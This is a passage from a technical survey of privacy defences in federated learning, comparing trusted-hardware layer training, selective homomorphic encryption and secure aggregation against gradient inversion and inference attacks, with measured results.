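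PPFL therefore trains a network from the input upwards, one layer at a time:

1. The server sends the current layer, encrypted, to clients whose protected area can hold it.
2. Each client runs its data through the finished lower layers in ordinary memory and passes the result into the protected area.
3. There it trains the new layer together with a small temporary classifier. The lower layers stay frozen, so no error signal has to leave the area.
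4. The client encrypts the trained layer and uploads it, and the server averages the uploads inside its own protected area.
5. When the layer has converged, or after a fixed number of rounds, the server publishes it and starts on the next.

PPFL's server operator sees only the final average of each layer, whereas FedPart, which also trains single layers, exposes every client's update to the server. In PPFL, the client's own data stays in ordinary memory, so the protected area on a device mainly shields the other clients, whose data a curious participant could try to infer from successive versions of the model.

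Mo and colleagues attacked two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for AlexNet and then for VGG9, a deeper network.

| Attack | Measure | Ordinary federated learning | PPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Mean squared error (higher is safer) | 0.017, 0.008 | About 1.3 |
| Inferring a property of the data | AUROC (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.93, 0.86 | About 0.5 |
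| Membership inference | Precision (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.51, 0.51 |

The results in the first two rows are largely expected from the design, because those attacks need gradients and PPFL releases none. The membership test is more informative because the attacker could use the published layers, though not the last layer, which stays in the protected area even after training. Nasr and colleagues had found that the second-to-last layer of an overfitted AlexNet leaked nearly as much as the last, so PPFL's result may not hold for every model.

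The amount of data PPFL sends depends heavily on the network. Mo and colleagues measured how much it sent to match the accuracy that ordinary federated training reached in 150 rounds. Traffic ranged from 0.38 times the ordinary amount for a small digit network to 2.87 times for VGG9, whose early layers need very large temporary classifiers. Training two layers at a time cut the VGG9 figure to 1.07 times. PPFL often needed fewer rounds because it reached the target before it had trained all the layers. On digits with two classes per client, it stopped at 96.0%, below the 97.1% target. With VGG9 and two classes per client, accuracy peaked at about 55% after the second layer and then fell as more layers were added.

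Training every layer for one round took, in total, 2.4 times as long as one ordinary round for the digit network, 3.8 times for AlexNet and 7.6 times for VGG9. Most of the extra time came from repeating the forward pass and training the temporary classifiers. The protected area itself added at most 15% to processor time, 18% to memory use and 21% to energy use.

### GradSec: shielding only the layers an attack needs

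*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) puts TrustZone's usable secure memory at only 3 to 5 MB. The paper's system, GradSec, trains the whole network but shields only selected layers. An earlier system, DarkneTZ, could shield only neighbouring layers, so shielding an early and a late layer meant shielding every layer between them. GradSec can shield layers that aren't adjacent, or move a window of shielded layers from round to round.

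To test whether the exposed layers are harmless, they deleted the shielded layers' gradients from the attacker's data and ran the attacks on what remained. The table covers a five-layer image network, with overhead measured on a Raspberry Pi.

| Attack | Shielded layers | Attack's result, before and after | Extra training time | Secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 2 | Recognisable, then blurred | 20% | 0.57 MB |
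| Membership inference | 5 | AUROC 0.95, then 0.85 | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Property inference | 2 to 5 | AUROC 0.99, then 0.85 | 266% | 1.84 MB |
| Property inference | Moving window of two | AUROC 0.99, then 0.78 | 58% | Up to 1.69 MB |

The exposed layers still leaked membership information, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Shielding the last four layers instead of one lowered the membership score by only about another 5%. Shielding layers 2 and 5 to defend against both reconstruction and membership inference added 235% to training time. DarkneTZ would have to shield layers 2 to 5 for the same purpose, which would add 266%. Most of the added time is spent allocating secure memory for the large last layer.

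The reconstruction result has another problem. Ait Messaoud and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the device outside the protected area. If only layer 2 is shielded, layer 1 processes the photograph in ordinary memory, where the attacker could copy it without inverting any gradient.

### Adding numbers the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption, which FedHealth relied on, needs no special hardware. In an additively homomorphic scheme, anyone can combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum. In the Paillier scheme, the combining step is multiplication, so the product of the ciphertexts for 5 and 7 decrypts to 12. The clients, but not the server, hold the secret key. Each client encrypts its update, the server combines the ciphertexts, and the clients decrypt the total. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (Huang, Samaraweera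 and colleagues, 2025) explains that many newer systems instead use a scheme called CKKS because it works directly on decimal numbers, with small rounding errors, and packs many of them into one ciphertext.

Even with packing, the ciphertexts are large. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, measured how much whole models grew when encrypted for three clients. An 18-layer ResNet went from 48 MB to 797 MB, BERT from 418 MB to 6.8 GB, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 13.5 GB to 417 GB. At the upload speed of 0.25 MB per second that Sidahmed and colleagues cite for phones, the encrypted ResNet would take 53 minutes to send instead of about three.

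In the basic form of homomorphic encryption, all clients share one secret key, so if one client passes it to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's updates. Threshold versions split the key so that several clients have to cooperate to decrypt. Either way, the clients usually decrypt the averaged model, so encryption does not stop one client from extracting text that the model has memorised from another client's data.

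### FedML-HE: encrypting the most sensitive parameters

Jin and colleagues reduce the cost by encrypting only some parameters. For each weight w, a client computes the sensitivity

(1/K) Σₖ |∂/∂yₖ (∂ℓ/∂w)|,

where ℓ is the loss and yₖ is the true output for example k. The formula measures how much the weight's gradient would change if the true output changed. The clients encrypt their sensitivities, the server adds them up, and the most sensitive share p of the parameters becomes a mask that all clients use. The clients then encrypt the masked parameters and send the rest openly.

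For an image transformer with 86 million parameters, encrypting 10% of the model multiplied the traffic by 2.6, encrypting 30% by 5.7, and encrypting all of it by 16.6. On a small image network, encrypting the top 10% of parameters stopped the gradient matching attack of Zhu and colleagues, whereas encrypting randomly chosen parameters began to help only at 42.5%. On BERT, encrypting the top 30% protected text better than encrypting a random 75%. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the top 30% together with the first and last layers.

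They also state a differential privacy guarantee, but it applies only if clients add noise to every unencrypted parameter, which is optional in the system. If adding noise to the whole model gives a privacy loss of ε, encrypting the top share p of parameters reduces it to (1 − p)²ε under their assumptions. At p = 0.3 that is 49% of the original ε, which would still be very large for a model with millions of separately noised parameters.

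### What an attacker can do with the unencrypted part

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on FedML-HE, tested this directly in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Their attacker recognises the encrypted entries and works only from the rest. Each batch holds one record, and the attacker knows its label. The table shows the smallest share of the gradient that clients had to encrypt to reduce the attack's success to a chosen level (for text, a ROUGE-1 of at most 0.2). A dash means no share they tried was enough.

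| Attack | Model | Chosen by FedML-HE's sensitivity | Chosen by size of gradient | Chosen by size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' | Two small image networks | 30% | 20% | – |
| LAMP | BERT | – | 40% | – |
| LAMP | GPT-2 | – | 10% | – |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% |

In the text experiments, which used CoLA sentences, FedML-HE's measure failed against LAMP. Encrypting the largest gradient entries worked better and needed no extra computation. Encrypting whole layers protected the sentences poorly. With all of GPT-2's attention layers encrypted (about 23% of the parameters), LAMP still reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.71. When clients encrypted one fifth of the layers, the score ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which fifth. This fits the earlier finding that one middle layer's gradient can be enough to reconstruct a sentence.

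DAGER's row probably shows only that the published attack breaks when entries are missing, not that encrypting those entries protects them. The entries of a gradient matrix depend on one another. Suppose a client's gradient has the rows (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (−3, −1, −2), and the client encrypts the −1. The attacker can divide −3 by 1.5 to find that the second row is −2 times the first, then calculate the missing entry as 0.5 × −2 = −1. The query gradients that DAGER uses also have far fewer independent numbers than entries, so if a client encrypts a tenth of the entries at scattered positions, an attacker can often work them out from the others.

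Hiding whole columns prevents this, but an attacker may not need the hidden columns. *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) encrypts selected columns of LoRA's A matrix, each of which corresponds to one coordinate of the input, and swaps columns to hide which ones it encrypted. With a single column encrypted, DAGER's ROUGE-1 on batches of four fell from 90.3 to 66.4 on SST-2 and from 59.1 to 24.9 on Rotten Tomatoes, and it recovered nothing from batches of eight or more. But DAGER's span test should work almost as well with one coordinate left out, and an attacker who tried each possible position for the missing column would probably recover much more.

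A theoretical bound that Huang and colleagues review points the same way. For a network with two layers, m hidden neurons and d input values, the attacker's error is at least of the order

σd / ((1 − p)m),

where p is the hidden share of the gradient and σ is the noise on the visible part. Hiding 30% raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4. If the visible part has no noise, the bound is zero whatever the share. *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) accordingly treats the unencrypted parameters as a risk, and adds noise and scrambling to them.

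Selective encryption also saves less computation and communication when clients choose different parameters to encrypt. The server can add a parameter's ciphertexts only if every client encrypts it, so the shared mask has to include every parameter that any client chose. If ten clients each pick a tenth of the model independently, the mask covers 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the model. *SelectiveShield* (2025) describes this growth as a basic conflict between homomorphic encryption and differences in clients' data. FedML-HE avoids the growth by using one averaged mask, which may miss parameters that are sensitive for an unusual client.

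### Two schemes from 2026

Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav (2026), in *HADES*, divide the input instead of the model. They use a statistical method to pick the features they consider most sensitive, and train one network on these entirely under encryption. A second, unencrypted network trains on the remaining features, and the system combines the two networks' scores. Keeping the encrypted network small matters because encrypted training of a whole network can take hours to days. The researchers tested the design with iDLG, an attack from 2020. However, if the unencrypted network starts with a fully connected layer, its gradients still expose its inputs. The protection therefore depends on the remaining features being harmless.

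In *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), each client trains an adapter and a head on a frozen public model, keeps the adapter, and uploads the change in its head once, encrypted. The server merges the heads without decrypting them. To classify a new example, a client encrypts its features, the server applies the encrypted head, and a group of clients jointly releases only the label. Uploading once matters because attackers can learn more from repeated observation. In one attack that the paper cites, an adversary identified 25.3% of training examples from many rounds but 0.18% from one snapshot, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in both cases.

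On five tasks, HE-OFT reached 61–79% accuracy, compared with 20–48% for a client training alone. It kept 85–96% of the accuracy of a model that all the clients could see. Each query took 7–29 minutes on one processor core, or 1–4 minutes with a graphics card, which might be acceptable for infrequent medical decisions but not for predicting text on a keyboard.

### Secure aggregation when clients send different layers

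Secure aggregation, which uses masks that cancel out, adds far less traffic than homomorphic encryption. However, Jin and colleagues point out that it requires clients to coordinate, and that if one drops out, some masks do not cancel. Homomorphic encryption does not have this problem because the server adds whichever updates arrive.

With partial updates, clients need masks only for the layers they send. In FedPart, all clients send the same layer, so the server gets the sum over every client in the round. When clients send different layers, each layer's sum covers only the clients that sent it. If 20 clients each pick one of the 21 trainable parts of an 18-layer ResNet at random, the chance that a given client is the only one to pick its part is (20/21)¹⁹, or about 40%. The sum for that part is then just that client's update. With 100 clients, the chance falls below 1%.

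Having only two clients send updates is hardly safer than having one, since each can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. Kanpak and colleagues note that all clients but one can together find the remaining client's update in the same way. With homomorphic encryption, the server cannot read an update sent by only one client, but every client with the key can.

A handful of senders may also be too few to protect the text that language models are trained on. Under FedSGD, DAGER's token limit applies to all the senders combined. If each client contributes 100 tokens, seven clients sending GPT-2's early layers stay under that model's limit of 768, and 40 clients sending LLaMA-2's early layers stay under its limit of 4,096. The attacker would recover the sentences without learning who wrote them, though the text itself may identify the writers.

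Clients could send masked zeros for the layers they did not train. This hides which clients trained each layer, but the sum still contains only the real updates, and the masked zeros take as much bandwidth as real updates. A better remedy is to assign layers to large groups of clients, extending the group assignment used in ParaBlock++. A malicious server could still assign a layer only to the client it is targeting, so clients should refuse to send a layer unless the protocol proves that enough others are sending it in the same round.
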